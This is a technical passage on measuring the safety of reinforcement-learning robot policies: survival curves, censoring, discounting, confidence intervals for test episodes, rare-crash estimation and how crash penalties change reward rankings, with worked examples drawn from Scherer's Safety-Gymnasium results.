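If the hazard (the probability of crashing at each step) is constant, SAC's survival probability of 0.71 over 1,000 steps implies a hazard of 1 − 0.71^(1/1000) = 0.000342 and an episode length of 0.29/0.000342, or about 847 steps. The reported length is 53 steps shorter than this prediction, and those for the RARE versions are 56 and 72 steps shorter than theirs. Crashes seem to come well before the middle of the run, while a constant hazard would put the average crash only slightly before it.

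Scherer allowed an error of 0.1 in survival probability and 25 steps in length, which is too loose to rule out a constant hazard. If SAC's true survival probability were 0.61, a constant hazard would predict 789 steps, close to the reported 794. But early crashes are the more likely explanation. If both numbers came from the same test episodes, such an error in survival probability is unlikely, because a batch with unusually few crashes would normally have a longer mean length as well. The gap between predicted and reported length also has the same sign for all three policies, though each policy comes from a single training run.

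The measured hazard could fall over time for two reasons. The hazard may really fall during a run, for instance because the robot sometimes starts next to a hazard zone and is safer once it has moved away. Alternatively, some layouts may be harder than others, because the Goal task places its hazard zones and vases at random in each episode. Runs on hard layouts crash early, so the runs that last longer are mostly on easy ones. The hazard measured across all runs then falls, even if it is constant on each layout.

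A simple mixture of layouts reproduces Scherer's SAC figures. Suppose 31% of layouts have a constant hazard of 2.8 crashes per 1,000 steps and the other 69% have a hazard of zero. The survival probability is then 0.71 and the mean episode length is 794 steps. The real layouts surely vary more gradually than this, but the example shows that these two averages are not enough to distinguish a falling hazard from a mix of layouts.

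The same problem arose with Ord's model. Ord noted in a footnote that mixing easier and harder tasks would make the overall hazard appear to fall. Later fits did show a falling hazard, and Ord concluded that the hazard of AI agents probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the fitted curves cannot support this conclusion. For the two families of curves that researchers usually fit, any curve with a steadily falling hazard could also come from a mixture of tasks, each with a constant or even a rising hazard.

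Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. The robot could be tested twice on each of a set of randomly chosen layouts. If all layouts were equally hard, it would survive both runs on 0.71² = 50% of them. In the mixture above, it would survive both on about 69%, because it survives the easy layouts both times. The second run adds information only if something random, such as the policy's choice of actions, can change between runs. If the policy and simulator are deterministic, the second run repeats the first.

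A better starting procedure may be enough to fix the policy if the danger lies in the first few steps. If the danger lies in certain layouts, the policy has to learn to handle them, and an operator who restarts on a hard layout will face the same risk again.

### Mean time to failure

Mean time to failure is the average of T with no time limit, which equals the sum of S(t) over all t from 0 upward. It is 800 steps for the late policy and 1/h, or about 2,150 steps, for the steady one. For the early policy it is infinite if the runs that survive the start never crash. Mean time to failure differs from the average number of steps between crashes when the policy restarts every 1,000 steps, which is 4,000 for the early policy.

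Mean time to failure is most useful for machines that almost never fail but are certain to fail eventually. *Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) applies it to simple models of walking robots on uneven ground. If the slope varies at random and can occasionally be extreme, every such robot eventually falls, so its probability of surviving a long enough run is close to zero. Mean time to failure still distinguishes a robot that falls after 20 steps from one that walks for 100,000.

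They calculate it without waiting for falls. They divide the robot's possible states into a finite grid and use the simulator to find P(i, j), the probability of moving from state i to state j in one step. The mean time to failure m(i) from state i then satisfies

m(i) = 1 + Σ P(i, j) × m(j),

where the sum covers the states in which the robot has not fallen. The 1 counts the step that the robot is taking, and the sum is the average time left after it.

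A car with only two states shows the calculation. On open road, it stays there with probability 0.99 and enters a tight spot with probability 0.01. In a tight spot, it returns to open road with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.4 and crashes with probability 0.1. The two equations are

m(open) = 1 + 0.99 × m(open) + 0.01 × m(tight)

m(tight) = 1 + 0.5 × m(open) + 0.4 × m(tight),

and their solution is 610 steps from open road and 510 from a tight spot.

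After a while, the starting state hardly matters, and the survival curve shrinks by nearly the same factor λ at every step. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities P(i, j) between non-failure states. The hazard is then close to 1 − λ, and the mean time to failure is about 1/(1 − λ). For the car, λ is 0.99836, which gives 608 steps.

One of Byl and Tedrake's models is a rimless wheel with eight spokes, rolling down a slope with a mean of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. Its λ is 0.999998446, so its mean time to failure is about 643,600 steps. Each step roughly halves the influence of the starting speed, and the mean time to failure is almost the same for every starting speed they tried. For a two-legged model, raising the slope's standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 degree cut the mean time to failure from about 180,000 steps to a few hundred at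 most. A reported mean time to failure therefore needs a description of the disturbances, just as a reported episode length needs its time limit.

*Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (Talele and Byl, 2019) applies the same method to a two-legged walking policy trained with PPO. Talele and Byl built a grid of 28,757 states from simulations in which the robot received strong pushes. The mean time to failure was about 32 steps with a 60% chance of a push in each gait cycle, and about 117 steps with a 20% chance. They could calculate the second figure from the same grid by changing the probabilities, without running new simulations. The method relies on the walker staying within a small part of its possible states, since a fine grid over all 13 state variables would be far too large.

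*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) trains policies to slow the long-run decay of survival probability by maximizing log λ, the limit of log S(t)/t as t grows. For the two-state car, log λ is −0.00165, so the probability of survival falls by about 0.16% per step.

The decay rate is a sensible target for a system that must run indefinitely, but it gives no weight to the start of the run. The early policy has a decay rate of zero, the best possible value, yet crashes in a fifth of its runs. The method also assumes that the system can eventually reach any safe state from any other. Random layouts that stay fixed for a whole episode break this assumption, because the car cannot drive from one layout into another. After enough steps, nearly all the surviving runs would be on the safest layouts, and the decay rate would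 describe only those. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fixed layout for their Safety-Gymnasium test.

### Time limits and unfinished runs

If a run reaches the time limit, we know that T is greater than H, but not by how much. Statisticians call this observation right-censored. Treating the limit as a crash would make the policy look worse than it is, and leaving the run out would discard a success. Counting the run as H steps is correct for episode length, which by definition covers only the first H steps, but underestimates mean time to failure.

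If every run has the same step limit and only a crash can end it early, S(t) is estimated as the share of runs with no crash by step t. When runs stop at different points without crashing, for example because a computer job ran out of time, the usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each step where a crash occurs, it divides the number of crashes at that step by the number of runs still going. It then multiplies the curve's previous value by 1 minus that fraction.

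Suppose that two of the six successful runs in the car example had stopped at step 500 because of a computer fault. By then the crashes at steps 55 and 240 have brought the curve to 0.8. At step 635, one of the six remaining runs crashes, and at step 870, one of the remaining five. The estimate is

0.8 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.53.

Counting the two interrupted runs as successes would give 0.6, and leaving them out would give 4/8 = 0.5. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses their first 500 steps and assumes only that they would have faced the same risk as the other runs after that.

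The survival estimate is wrong if it treats a run as censored when the run was stopped because it was about to crash, as when a supervisor presses the emergency button. Arkhangelskiy counts an operation that triggers a safety stop as a failure. An attempt that is unfinished when time runs out or the operator ends the episode counts as censored. A test with human supervisors needs a similar rule before it starts.

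Censoring can also affect training. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict whether a robot will survive a randomly chosen number of steps. If a recorded run ends without a crash before that number is reached, they label the example as survived. This label is too optimistic for runs that would have crashed soon after the recording ended. They list the lack of a proper correction as a limitation.

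A 1,000-step test also gives the survival curve for every shorter limit, as long as the policy behaves the same regardless of the limit. A frozen policy that does not observe the time remaining meets this condition. Policies retrained with a different limit and language models that know how long the task is may not. In four experiments with two language models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the steps shared by the short and long versions.

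### Discounting

Discounting future costs can reverse the order of the three policies. If a crash costs 1, the expected cost without discounting is 0.20 for the early policy, 0.37 for the steady one and 1 for the late one. With a discount factor of 0.99 applied from the start of the episode, late crashes add almost nothing to the total, and the expected costs become 0.20, 0.04 and 0.0003. The late policy appears safest even though it crashes in every episode, and it would meet a discounted cost budget of 0.1 that the early policy would exceed.

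Discounting has the same effect as ending the episode at random with a fixed probability at every step. With a factor of 0.99, that probability is 1% and the average run lasts 100 steps. The discounted cost is then roughly the probability of crashing before this random end, so it mainly measures the first few hundred steps. With a factor of 0.999, the average run lasts 1,000 steps and the discounted costs are 0.20, 0.24 and 0.45, so the policies are in the right order again. Cloete and colleagues object to discounted cost limits because many applications need a bound on the probability that a run violates the safety requirement.

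An algorithm with a discount factor of 0.99 can still learn to avoid late crashes, because it estimates future costs from every state it visits. Ten steps before a crash, the crash has a weight of 0.90. But a discounted total from the start of an episode is misleading if read as a crash probability.

Li and colleagues use discounting in training but not in evaluation, which is good practice in general. They call 1 − γ^L the survival mass of a run that lasts L more steps before a crash. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.63 for 100 steps, 0.993 for 500 and 0.99996 for 1,000, so it separates very short runs from the rest but barely separates longer runs from each other. Their method lowers the value of actions with a low predicted survival mass. They evaluate it by counting undiscounted steps up to a crash or the limit of 1,000. In a car task based on level 2 of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task, the average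 rose from 465 to 556 steps.

### Episodes that end at a goal

The formulas above no longer hold if reaching a goal also ends the episode, because a short episode may then be either a crash or a quick success. Scherer's Goal task avoids this because a new target appears after each success, but in many navigation and driving tasks the episode ends at the destination.

Suppose a policy makes 100 trips with a limit of 1,000 steps. It reaches the goal at step 200 in 60 trips, crashes at step 300 in 20 and runs out of time in 20. The mean episode length is 380 steps. If the policy drove at half the speed and reached the goal at step 400 in the same 60 trips, with the other 40 unchanged, the mean would rise to 500. Crashes per 1,000 steps would fall from 0.53 to 0.40, although the policy would still crash on one trip in five. For tasks like this, an evaluator should report the shares of runs that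 end in success, crash and timeout, and the average time for each.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate can also be misleading here. If the evaluator treats the 60 successes as censored, only 40 runs are still going at step 300. Half of them crash, so the estimated crash probability is 50%, even though only 20% of all runs end in a crash. The 50% would apply to a hypothetical task in which reaching the goal did not end the run and the successful runs faced the same risk as the others.

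Many studies of goal-reaching apply survival analysis with success as the event, so a curve that falls faster means the policy reaches the goal sooner. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same product of (1 − hazard) terms as above, but its hazard is the probability of reaching the goal at a given step. Arkhangelskiy plots the share of operations completed by each time and gives an unrecoverable failure an infinite completion time. Failed operations stay in the total but never count as complete, so the curve levels off below 100%. In the example of 100 trips, it would level off at 60%.

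Average completion time depends heavily on how the evaluator scores failures. *OSCAR* (2026), on robots that wait for obstacles to clear or choose another route, counts an unsuccessful run as the full limit of 3,600 seconds. Under that rule, a robot that succeeds in 200 seconds nine times out of ten has a mean of 540 seconds. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the mean would be 280. Arkhangelskiy found that even the ranking of policies can depend on the statistic used. One of four robot policies ranked third by average completion time with a cap of 240 seconds, but first by how often it beat a human operator's time.

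Ending the episode at the goal can also hide crashes that follow immediately. Li and colleagues tested robots that had to reach a goal and then stay there safely. Robots using an existing method often reached the goal but fell or hit something just afterwards. With a four-legged robot, Li and colleagues' method increased the average time spent at the goal from 277 to 684 steps, while the share of episodes that reached the goal changed much less. If the episodes had ended on arrival, the two methods would have looked far more alike. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* handles this by counting a success only after the agent has stayed at the goal for a set number of consecutive steps.

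## Estimating the measures from a limited number of test runs

The simulated car survived six of its ten test episodes, but policies with quite different survival probabilities could have produced that result. The exact 95% confidence interval, explained below, runs from 0.26 to 0.88. If the car had survived 60 of 100 episodes, the interval would be 0.50 to 0.70, and for 600 of 1,000 it would be 0.57 to 0.63. Running ten times as many episodes only shrinks the interval to about a third of its width, so an evaluator should decide how much error is acceptable before choosing the number of episodes.

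### Deep statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates a property of a random system by simulating it many times, and bounds the error of the estimate. Deep statistical model checking, the procedure Scherer used, applies this to a system controlled by a neural network. Each test episode of the frozen policy yields an outcome, such as "survived" or "lasted 870 steps". The evaluator keeps adding episodes until the probability that their average differs from the true value by more than a tolerance ε is below a small δ, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence.

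*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that statistical model checking treats the network as a black box but needs an executable model of the problem. The network's size and structure therefore don't matter, as long as it can be run. In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Zarei, Wang and Pajic applied the method to learned controllers for a simulated car on a hill, a two-legged robot and a magnetic levitation system.

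The error bound holds only for the simulator and starting conditions of the test. For example, Scherer's test episodes all start at the center of the map, so they cannot support a claim about a robot that starts next to a wall. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that final tests use scenarios held back from development. If the developers tuned a method on one rush-hour traffic pattern, the test should include other rush-hour patterns, not just the same one with a new random seed.

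### How many episodes a tolerance requires

For a yes-or-no outcome such as survival, the Okamoto bound gives a number of episodes k that is always sufficient:

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The number of test runs needed depends on the tolerance and the confidence level, but not on the policy, episode length or task complexity. At 95% confidence, ln(2/δ) is 3.69. The last column of the table gives the number needed with the exact interval when the survival probability is near 0.5, which is the worst case.

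| Tolerance for survival probability | Episodes, Okamoto bound | Episodes, exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 185 | about 105 |
| ±0.05 | 738 | about 400 |
| ±0.01 | 18,445 | 9,701 |

The two figures for ±0.01 come from Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), who compare such methods in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. They recommend against the Okamoto bound for probabilities because it needs many more episodes than the exact interval.

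Episode length is an average of numbers between 1 and H, so it needs the more general Hoeffding bound. For outcomes between a and b, it is

k ≥ (b − a)² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A tolerance of 25 steps requires about 2,950 episodes with a time limit of 1,000 steps, and about 740 with the Circle task's limit of 500 steps. In the 1,000-step case, the tolerance is 2.5% of the range, much stricter than a tolerance of 0.1 in survival probability.

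### Which of Scherer's differences hold up

Scherer used a tolerance of 0.1 for survival probability, while Gros and colleagues used 0.01 for the probability of reaching the goal, their main safety measure. By the Okamoto bound, the stricter tolerance requires a hundred times as many episodes.

If two estimates can each be off by 0.1, their difference can be off by 0.2, though 0.14 is a more realistic limit if the errors are independent and roughly normal. The table applies this to the point agent's results from the previous section and to a comparison for the car, also at level 2 of the Goal task with 5 points per target.

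| Comparison | Survival probability | Episode length |
|---|---|---|
| Point agent: SAC, RAREID-SAC, RAREPR-SAC | 0.71, 0.70, 0.62 | 794, 785, 723 |
| Car agent: PPO, RAREID-PPO | 0.85, 0.36 | 929, 524 |

The car's gap of 0.49 is much too large to be explained by testing error. The point agent's gap of 0.09 between SAC and RAREPR-SAC could be, and its gap of 0.01 between SAC and RAREID-SAC is not evidence of a difference. With a tolerance of 0.01, a gap of 0.09 would be clear evidence of one. An introductory example by Gros and colleagues has a gap of the same size, between RARE (0.74) and Go-Explore (0.65).

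The difference between RAREPR-SAC and SAC is clearer in episode length. RAREPR-SAC's episodes were 71 steps shorter, and an error of 25 steps in each estimate could explain only 50 of those. RAREPR-SAC therefore probably crashes earlier or more often than SAC, although the survival estimates are not precise enough to show this.

The survival estimates may also be more precise than their tolerance suggests. SAC's survival probability and mean length imply that its episode lengths have a standard deviation of at least 320 steps. Estimating the mean to within 25 steps then takes at least 640 episodes, even by the usual normal approximation. If the same episodes also supplied the survival estimate, its error would be about 0.035, and the gap of 0.09 would be convincing. Evaluators should always report how many episodes each test used, because readers can't rely on this inference without that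 number.

Scherer makes a similar point about RAREID-PPO, which did slightly better than PPO in the Goal task under the original reward. Because survival was low and the permitted error was 10 percentage points, Scherer considers it unclear whether the advantage would remain with stricter tests or more seeds. Another reason for caution is that the Goal task produced 100 survival estimates, covering five algorithms, two robots, two levels with obstacles and five reward schemes. At 95% confidence, about five of these estimates could be off by more than 0.1.

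Tight tolerances require many episodes when an algorithm tests its policy throughout training. On one map, Gros and colleagues tested the policy from each of 151 archived situations at every evaluation stage, with a tolerance of 0.05. By the Okamoto bound, this required about 111,000 episodes per stage, and a tolerance of 0.01 would have required 2.8 million.

### Exact intervals and tests without crashes

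The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution. For the car's four crashes in ten episodes, the lower limit is the crash probability at which four or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance. The upper limit is the probability at which four or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. These limits are 0.12 and 0.74, which correspond to the survival interval of 0.26 to 0.88 given above. In terms of the quantiles B of the beta distribution, the interval for x crashes in k episodes is

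B(δ/2; x, k − x + 1) to B(1 − δ/2; x + 1, k − x),

and standard statistics packages compute it.

The calculation is simpler when there are no crashes. A policy with crash probability p completes k episodes without a crash with probability (1 − p)^k. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or about 3/k.

| Episodes without a crash | Upper bound on crash probability |
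|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

A survival probability of "1.00" from 100 episodes is therefore compatible with a crash rate of 1 in 34 episodes. Showing that a policy crashes in at most 1 of 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes without a crash, or about 47,400 if one crash occurs. Tests on real roads need such long distances for the same reason.

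The two-sided interval has a slightly higher upper limit than the one-sided bound, 3.6% for 100 clean episodes, because it also allows a 2.5% chance of error in the other direction. A one-sided bound is appropriate when the only question is whether the policy is safe enough.

The textbook 95% interval for the crash probability fails badly when a test has no crashes. The interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k), where p̂ is the share of the k test episodes that ended in a crash. With no crashes, it runs from 0 to 0 and excludes any true probability above zero. If the true crash probability is 1%, this happens in 37% of 100-episode tests.

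Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. The textbook interval and several refinements, including the popular Wilson interval, reach the claimed coverage only on average over all possible values. Their coverage can be poor when the probability is near 0 or 1, as it is for a very safe policy. Of the eight tools they surveyed that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method by default.

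### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

Many tools let the user specify a tolerance and then choose the number of runs automatically. Budde and colleagues found ten tools that offered this option for probabilities, but only two used a sound method. Most of the others recomputed the interval after every run and stopped as soon as it was narrow enough.

That rule fails because the width of the interval depends on the same results as the estimate. Early good luck makes the policy look both safer and more predictable, so the test ends before later runs can correct the estimate. For example, suppose the rule uses the textbook interval and requires at least 10 episodes. A policy with a survival probability of 0.9 has a 35% chance of surviving all 10, in which case the interval has zero width and the test stops with an estimate of 1. Using the exact interval after every run makes such errors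 less severe, but the procedure is still unsound.

Scherer's minimum of 100 episodes avoids this problem for survival probability, whichever stopping rule the software used, because the textbook interval needs at most 97 episodes to reach ±0.1. The minimum helps less with episode length, where the number of episodes still depends on the spread observed so far.

Extending a failed test causes a similar error. Suppose an evaluator plans to run 29,956 episodes without a crash to show that the crash probability is at most 1 in 10,000, but sees exactly one crash and continues to 47,400 episodes, hoping to see no more. A policy with a crash probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass either test alone 5% of the time. With the extension, it would pass 7.6% of the time because it gets two chances.

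Budde and colleagues recommend calculating the number of episodes in advance for the worst case, a probability of 0.5, and then reporting the exact interval. For a margin of ±0.01, this gives 9,701 episodes. A two-step test can reduce this number when the policy is very safe or very unsafe. The evaluator allots part of the permitted 5% error to a rough first estimate, then uses that estimate to calculate how many episodes the second step needs. If a first test of 1,000 episodes has 20 crashes, roughly 1,500 more should be enough.

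### Intervals for episode length and return

The same problems affect averages, and they are worst when rare episodes have extreme values. Budde and colleagues give the example of a reward of 1,000 that occurs in one run out of 1,000, so the true mean is 1. In 61% of tests with 500 runs, the reward never occurs and the textbook interval is 0 to 0. They found that the nominal 95% interval contained the true mean in only 39% of tests. An episode cost that is usually zero but occasionally very large would behave the same way.

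They also tested the methods on 44 problems from a standard collection, repeating each test 5,000 times. The textbook interval with a fixed 1,000 runs had coverage significantly below 95% on 10 problems, though never below 90%. When sampling stopped as soon as the interval was narrow enough, coverage was significantly below 95% on 16 problems and as low as 72% on one. The Hoeffding bound and the method described next had coverage of at least 95% on every problem.

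The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality is recommended for averages from a fixed number of runs. It bounds the error in the whole distribution of outcomes. With 1,000 episodes at 95% confidence, the observed share of episodes below any given length is within 4.3 percentage points of the true share. To get the lower limit for the mean length, the evaluator replaces the longest 4.3% of episode lengths with the shortest possible length. For the upper limit, the evaluator replaces the shortest 4.3% with the maximum length, H.

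How much the DKW interval helps depends on the policy. If 1,000 episodes all crash at step 800, as with the "late" policy in the previous section, the DKW interval is about 766 to 809 steps, while the Hoeffding interval is twice as wide, at 757 to 843. But if the simulated car's ten results had appeared in the same proportions over 1,000 episodes, the DKW interval would be 737 to 821 and the Hoeffding interval 737 to 823. The two are almost the same there because many episodes reach the upper limit and others crash soon after the start. The DKW interval is never wider than the Hoeffding interval, so using it never loses precision. When the evaluator specifies a tolerance in advance instead of a number of runs, they still recommend the Hoeffding bound.

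Both methods require known limits on the outcome, which episode length always has but return may lack. If the reward per step is between 0 and r, the return over H steps is at most H × r. This limit may be far above what any real policy achieves, which would make the interval very wide. If crashes are penalized, the return also needs a lower limit below zero.

### Variation between episodes and between training seeds

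More test episodes do not reduce the variation between training seeds. With m seeds and n test episodes for each, the standard error of the algorithm's average survival probability is

√(B²/m + W²/(m × n)),

where B is the standard deviation of the true survival probability between seeds and W² is the average variance between episodes of the same policy. The table divides 1,000 test episodes in three ways, for an average survival probability of 0.7 and B = 0.15.

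| Seeds | Test episodes per seed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.05 |

Survival probability can vary widely between seeds. In Scherer's results for the car at level 1 of the Circle task, the survival probabilities of the five PPO policies had a standard deviation of 0.22 under the original reward. A test error of ±0.1 at 95% confidence corresponds to a standard error of about 0.05, so without test error the standard deviation would still have been about 0.21. For RAREID-PPO the standard deviation was 0.06, and much of that could be test error.

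A seed-level bootstrap estimates the uncertainty about an algorithm's average without assuming a normal distribution. Suppose five seeds, each tested for 200 episodes, have survival probabilities of 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.36. Their mean is 0.76. The procedure is:

1. Draw five values from this list at random, with replacement. One draw might be 0.88, 0.36, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.36.
2. Calculate their mean, here 0.68.
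3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the means.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The resulting 95% interval is about 0.55 to 0.89. The lower limit depends mostly on how often the bad seed appears, since about 6% of five-seed draws include it three or more times.

Pooling all the episodes would give 760 survivors out of 1,000 and an interval of about 0.73 to 0.79. This interval is less than a sixth as wide, but pooling treats 200 runs of the same policy as 200 independent observations of the algorithm. The interval would be valid only for the average survival probability of these five policies.

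Even the bootstrap interval is probably too narrow with five seeds. It cannot extend beyond the best and worst observed values, and it cannot account for a kind of failure that none of the five had. The usual interval based on the t distribution would be 0.48 to 1.04. Its upper end is impossible, but its width better reflects the uncertainty left by five seeds. With only one seed, as in Scherer's Goal task, every bootstrap sample is identical and there is no interval to report. An evaluator should also list the individual values, because a mean of 0.76 does not show that four policies were fairly safe and one was not.

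### Estimating rare crashes

A fixed error tolerance is of little use when crashes are rare. An error of 0.01 is small for a crash probability of 0.3 but a hundred times as large as a crash probability of 1 in 10,000. Relative error is a better target. Ordinary simulation needs about 100 crashes to reduce the standard error to 10% of the estimate, which takes about 100 million episodes if there is one crash per million.

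Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects the estimate for this change. It weights each crash by the probability of its conditions in reality divided by their probability in the test. Suppose a drone has three sensors that each fail independently in 1% of episodes, and it crashes only if all three fail. The crash probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the evaluator raises the failure rate to 50%, an eighth of the test episodes crash, and each crash has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008, so the estimate is still one in a million. With 1,000 episodes, its relative standard error is about 8%. Ordinary simulation would need about 143 million episodes to reach the same precision.

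The method assumes that the evaluator knows the real probabilities of the conditions and has made the ones that lead to crashes more common. Suppose the drone also crashes in 1 of every 10,000 episodes in which all sensors work, because of a flaw nobody has noticed. Its true crash probability is then about 98 in a million. But all sensors work in only an eighth of the test episodes, so there is a 99% chance that 1,000 test episodes include no such crash. The estimate would then stay near one in a million, with a misleadingly small standard error. Running some ordinary episodes as well, with conditions at their real probabilities, is a sensible check. In this example, 30,000 ordinary episodes would reveal the flaw about 95% of the time.

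*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* estimates the probability that a network violates a requirement on a single input, and it too relies on an assumed distribution of inputs. If that distribution is wrong, running more simulations does not correct the estimate.

Importance splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and divides the path to a crash into stages, such as coming within two meters of an obstacle, then within half a meter, then touching it. The evaluator saves the states in which runs reach each stage and starts many new runs from them. If one run in 100 reaches the first stage, and one restarted run in 100 reaches each later stage, the crash probability is 0.01³, or one in a million, and a few thousand runs are enough for a rough estimate.

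Splitting requires a simulator that can restore saved states, an ability Scherer had to add to Safety-Gymnasium for RARE. It also requires randomness after the restart and a measure of danger that rises gradually before a crash. If a policy sometimes swerves into a wall from a safe distance, the intermediate stages don't help find those crashes. Gros and colleagues note that splitting resembles RARE's restarts, but add that it assumes knowledge of the state space that RARE doesn't need.

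Adaptive stress testing searches for likely crashes instead of estimating how often crashes happen. A second learning agent controls the disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other cars. It earns a reward for causing a crash and loses reward for improbable disturbances, usually in proportion to the negative logarithm of their probability. The search therefore favors the most probable sequence of events that leads to a crash, and developers can use that sequence to see what to fix.

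The share of search runs that crash is not a crash probability, because the second agent is trying to cause crashes. The probability of the worst sequence found doesn't measure the total risk either, because many less likely sequences can add up to a larger risk. For example, a million different crash sequences with a probability of one in 10 billion each cause a crash in 1 of 10,000 episodes, which is far more often than a single sequence with a probability of one in a billion. If the search finds no crash, the policy may be safe or the second agent may have learned poorly, so the result gives no upper bound on the crash probability, whereas 30,000 crash-free episodes under normal conditions do.

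## Reading safety numbers against reward

Even a precise survival probability does not show whether a policy completes its task. A robot that never left its starting point in Scherer's Goal task would survive every episode, because nothing there moves toward it. Evaluators therefore have to read safety numbers alongside reward. But reward is not independent of safety, because a crash leaves a policy less time to collect reward.

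### Return and episode length

If a task pays reward at every step, the average return is

return = reward per step × episode length − crash penalty × (1 − S(H)),

where reward per step is the total reward before penalties, divided by the total number of steps. The Circle task works this way. At level 0, which has no walls, Scherer measured an average return of 20.71 for the car trained with PPO. Every episode there lasts 500 steps, so the car earned about 0.041 per step. A car that earned at the same rate but had a mean episode length of 250 steps would have a return of about 10.4. If more training then raised its episode length to 400 steps, its return would rise to 16.6, even if it drove just as fast and just as close to the edge.

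Higher return and longer episodes in such a task are largely the same result. Dividing return by episode length helps separate them. Suppose one policy has a return of 16 over 400 steps and another has 18 over 480 steps. The second earns more per episode but less per step (0.0375 against 0.040), which suggests it drives more slowly or keeps farther from the edge.

The link also creates some incentive to avoid crashes when they carry no penalty. At a reward of 0.041 per step, a crash at step 100 forfeits about 16 points of future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, that loss counts for at most about 4 points in training, so Scherer's crash penalty of 2.5 increases it substantially. Scherer's standard algorithms did better in the Circle task with the penalty, but they also trained for five times as many steps, so the penalty may not be the reason.

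In the Goal task, a longer episode raises the return only if the robot uses the extra steps to get closer to targets or reach them. The original reward is positive for each reduction in distance to the target and negative for each increase, so driving away from a target and back again adds up to zero.

When a task subtracts reward at every step, the link between survival and reward reverses, because an early crash stops the losses. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) uses a small maze that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.01 per step, with a limit of 1,000 steps. Entering a forbidden cell adds cost but does not end the episode. If it did, a policy that had not yet found the goal would gain by crashing early unless the crash penalty were about 10 or more.

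### How bonuses and penalties change the ranking

Three hypothetical policies show how much the ranking depends on the designer's choices. Each policy collects targets in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and a crash ends the episode.

| Policy | Targets per episode | Survival probability | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12 | 0.5 | 750 |
| Careful | 8 | 0.9 | 960 |
| Parked | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |

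Each target is worth 1 point. The next table adds either a penalty for each crash or a bonus for each step survived.

| Reward scheme | Fast | Careful | Parked | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 12 | 8 | 0 | Fast |
| Crash penalty of 5 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Fast |
| Crash penalty of 20 | 2 | 6 | 0 | Careful |
| Crash penalty of 100 | −38 | −2 | 0 | Parked |
| Bonus of 0.05 per step | 49.5 | 56 | 50 | Careful |
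| Bonus of 0.25 per step | 199.5 | 248 | 250 | Parked |

Two policies have equal returns when the penalty equals the difference in their target reward divided by the difference in their crash probability. This penalty is 4/0.4 = 10 for the fast and careful policies and 8/0.1 = 80 for the careful and parked policies, so the careful policy has the highest return for any penalty between 10 and 80. With a survival bonus, the corresponding range is about 0.02 to 0.2 per step. A large bonus also makes the returns look similar. At 0.25 per step, the returns of the careful and parked policies differ by less than 1%, even though the parked policy does nothing.

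Scherer's sparse reward for the Goal task includes a crash penalty of 2.5. With targets worth 1, 5 or 10 points, a policy must reach more than 2.5, 0.5 or 0.25 targets per crash, respectively, to get a higher return than standing still. With 1 point per target, every algorithm had a negative average return at level 2 for both robots. Scherer concluded that the policies had not learned the task and that their good safety figures reflected inaction. However, the policies cannot have been completely inactive, because a robot that never moves has a return of 0.

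### A safer policy that barely does the task

The car at level 2 with 5 points per target shows the problem most clearly. PPO looks far safer than RAREID-PPO by survival probability and episode length, but its return is less than a quarter of RAREID-PPO's. The first three numeric columns below come from Scherer's thesis, and the other three are calculated from them. The last row adds the point agent trained with SAC on the same task.

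| Robot and algorithm | Survival probability | Episode length | Return | Targets per episode | Crashes per target | Crashes per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, PPO | 0.85 | 929 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Car, RAREID-PPO | 0.36 | 524 | 5.58 | 1.44 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| Point agent, SAC | 0.71 | 794 | 5.86 | 1.32 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The return is 5 times the number of targets minus 2.5 times the probability of a crash. For PPO, this gives (1.30 + 2.5 × 0.15)/5 = 0.34 targets per episode. This assumes that the reported return includes the crash penalty, which is likely, because Scherer's test script rebuilds the environment with the training settings. If the return excludes the penalty, the two car policies have 0.58 and 0.57 crashes per target, still about equal.

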